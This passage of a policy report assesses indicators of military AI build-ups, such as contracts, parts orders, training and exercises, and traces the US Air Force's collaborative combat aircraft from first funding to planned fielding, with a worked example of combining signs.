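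| State contracts with AI developers | 1–5 years (J) | Low: ministries also buy chatbots | High in the US, low in China | High: both parties like publicity |
| Cyber tests of AI models | Weeks to a year (J) | Medium: live defenders are harder to beat | High for public models, very low for secret ones | Low: outsiders can run the tests |
| Intelligence agency using a model first | Weeks to months (J) | Medium: the purpose may be defensive | Low: usually known only from leaks or lawsuits | Medium: officials can plant a leak |
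| Many researchers going quiet on one subject | About 5 years (M, one case) | Medium to high: they give up credit for their work | Medium: the analyst must know who used to publish | Medium: a state can order silence |
| Budget requests | 2–12 years (M) | Low: the legislature may refuse | High in the US, low in China | High: asking is free |
| Production contracts | Months for small drones, years for aircraft (M) | Medium: the product may not work | High in the US, low in China | Low: cancelling is expensive |
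| Orders for parts | 6 months–2 years (J) | Medium, or high for parts that only autonomous weapons need | Low: trade records mix civilian and military goods | Low: the buyer has to pay |
| Drone and munitions output | Up to a year (J) | Medium: a count does not show quality | Medium: analysts estimate it from factories and wreckage | Medium: officials can quote capacity as output |
| Doctrine texts and new commands | 1–10 years (J) | Low: old units may only get new names | High: governments announce them | High: documents are cheap |
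| Operator training and new careers | 6 months–3 years (J) | High: people give up other work | Low: armed forces publish little | Low: it takes years of staff time |
| Exercises by ordinary units | Months to 2 years (J) | High: they show that ordinary troops can use the system | Medium: outsiders see the exercise but rarely the results | Medium: umpires can script a success |
| Sustained use in war | None to a few months (J) | High: the enemy is trying to defeat the system | Medium: each side publishes selectively | Low: the enemy's losses are hard to stage |

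### Early signs and clear signs

Indicators mostly become clear late, because each step towards the battlefield rules out other uses. Early ones are mostly ambiguous. A chip, for example, can serve a chatbot, a drug company or a cyber unit. A battalion that has spent a year training with attack drones has only one plausible purpose, but it has already had that year to prepare.

Electricity is an even earlier sign than chips and even less specific. JPMorganChase cites figures of 53.7 gigawatts of datacentre capacity in the United States and 31.9 in China, a ratio of about 1.7 to 1, whereas the customs data on chips suggest about 7 to 1. An analyst who relied on electricity would see a build-up sooner but greatly underestimate the American lead in compute.

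How late a sign can come and still be useful depends on how long the response takes. Lockheed Martin's plan to more than triple its output of Patriot interceptors runs from January 2026 to the end of 2030. A government that started such a plan only after a rival's drones had won a battle would need almost five years to complete it. Patching software can take days, so even a late sign of a cyber threat may be useful. It makes sense for governments to begin slow, cheap preparations, such as paying for spare factory capacity, when early signs appear, and to wait for clearer signs before taking expensive or provocative steps.

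Sarma and colleagues advise against tying automatic responses to AI milestones. AI systems have already passed several that would once have seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. They recommend fixed triggers for reassessing plans instead. Early signs are better used to prompt a review, because little is lost if a sign turns out to mean nothing.

### How the order depends on the route

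For a sudden cyber capability, research automation and model tests are the leading indicators. Factory output is of almost no use because nobody has to manufacture the weapon. Even the leading indicators may give very little warning. The NSA began deploying Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the same month the UK AI Security Institute published its test of the model, so a rival who learned of the capability from that test had a few weeks' warning at best. Research automation could give more warning, but outsiders can see little of it in China.

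Parts and production contracts are the leading indicators of mass autonomy, in which a force fields very large numbers of self-guided weapons. Of the parts, small computing modules are the best sign that the drones will steer themselves. Frontier models' test scores are a weak indicator, because drone software has to run on a small onboard chip. A country could fall further behind in frontier models while its drone force improved rapidly.

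Faster weapons science would probably show up first as specialists no longer publishing some of their work, and only much later in shipyards and sea trials. A government worried about all three routes needs a separate list of indicators for each, because a single ranking would put some indicators at the top that are useless for the threat it faces.

### An autonomous aircraft from first funding to service

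The public record on the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft is long enough to date most of the indicators. The first funding is the hardest to date. General Atomics had tried out its design approach with the Air Force Research Laboratory before it won a development contract, according to Evertiq's *US Air Force awards GA-ASI production contract for FQ-42A CCA* (2026). The Russian report *ВВС США заключили производственные контракты по программе БАК CCA*, from ЦАМТО, traces the company's aircraft to the laboratory's experimental XQ-67A.

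| Date | Event | Indicator that moved |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2024 | The laboratory pays for the XQ-67A, which first flies that month | Research funding |
| Spring 2024 | General Atomics and Anduril win prototype contracts | Contracts |
| April–May 2025 | Anduril starts ground tests, and the Air Force picks a base for the first unit | Developer's tests, organisation |
| August and October 2025 | The two prototypes make their first flights | Developers' tests |
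| April 2026 | The Air Force asks Congress for money to buy the aircraft | Budget request |
| June 2026 | Both companies win production contracts | Production contracts |
| July 2026 | An experimental unit practises refuelling and reloading | Training |
| Late 2026 | Four aircraft join a large exercise | Exercises |
| Summer 2027 (planned) | The Air Force chooses its main supplier of autonomy software | Software contract |
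| End of the decade (planned) | The Air Force has bought more than 150 | Fielding |

About 26 months passed between the Air Force's prototype and production contracts for uncrewed fighters. AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* quotes General Atomics as saying that manufacturing was "already well underway" when the production contract arrived. An analyst who could see the company's orders for parts would have known that production had started before one who waited for the announcement. The Air Force also picked a base for the aircraft before either had flown.

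The contract is weaker evidence of autonomy than it looks. According to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026), three companies are still competing to supply the first software, so the airframes went into production about a year before the software is due to be chosen. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software provides a combat capability that meets the service's needs. Disclosure of that payment would be better evidence of autonomy than the number of airframes.

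Neither company's order has a published size or value. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü, in *500 adet harp uçağı için seri üretime geçildi*, puts the purchase request for 2027 at $996.5 million. At ЦАМТО's estimate of up to $30 million per aircraft, that would buy about 33 if all of it went to aircraft. Congress has not approved the request. The official targets also change quickly. In June the Air Force talked about more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, and by September it wanted at least 500 by 2032. Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, describes this as a step up from its recent plans.

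More than two years after the prototype contracts, no ordinary squadron flies the aircraft yet. If the Air Force meets its schedule, a rival that noticed those contracts will have had five to six years to prepare for a fleet of 150, about two years more than one that waited for the production contracts.

### Combining signs

A production contract can end in a product that nobody can use. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) says this has often happened with the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, citing the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a headset for soldiers. Orders for parts may only build up a stockpile, and a training course may be a small experiment. Because these innocent explanations differ, they are less likely to all apply at once.

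Suppose contracts, parts orders and training each appear in 60 percent of real build-ups and 20 percent of other cases, independently. An analyst who raises the alarm on contracts alone catches 60 percent of real build-ups and has false alarms in 20 percent of other cases. If she waits for any two of the three signs, she catches 65 percent and has false alarms in 10 percent. Waiting for all three cuts false alarms to less than 1 percent, but she misses 78 percent of real build-ups.

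The gain depends on the signs being independent. If every contract leads to parts orders, those two signs always appear together, and the two-out-of-three rule gives the same results as watching contracts alone. Training is more valuable as a third sign because a different part of the armed forces has to find the people, time and money for it. The collaborative combat aircraft have contracts and a working production line, but so far the main evidence of training comes from a unit whose job is to experiment.
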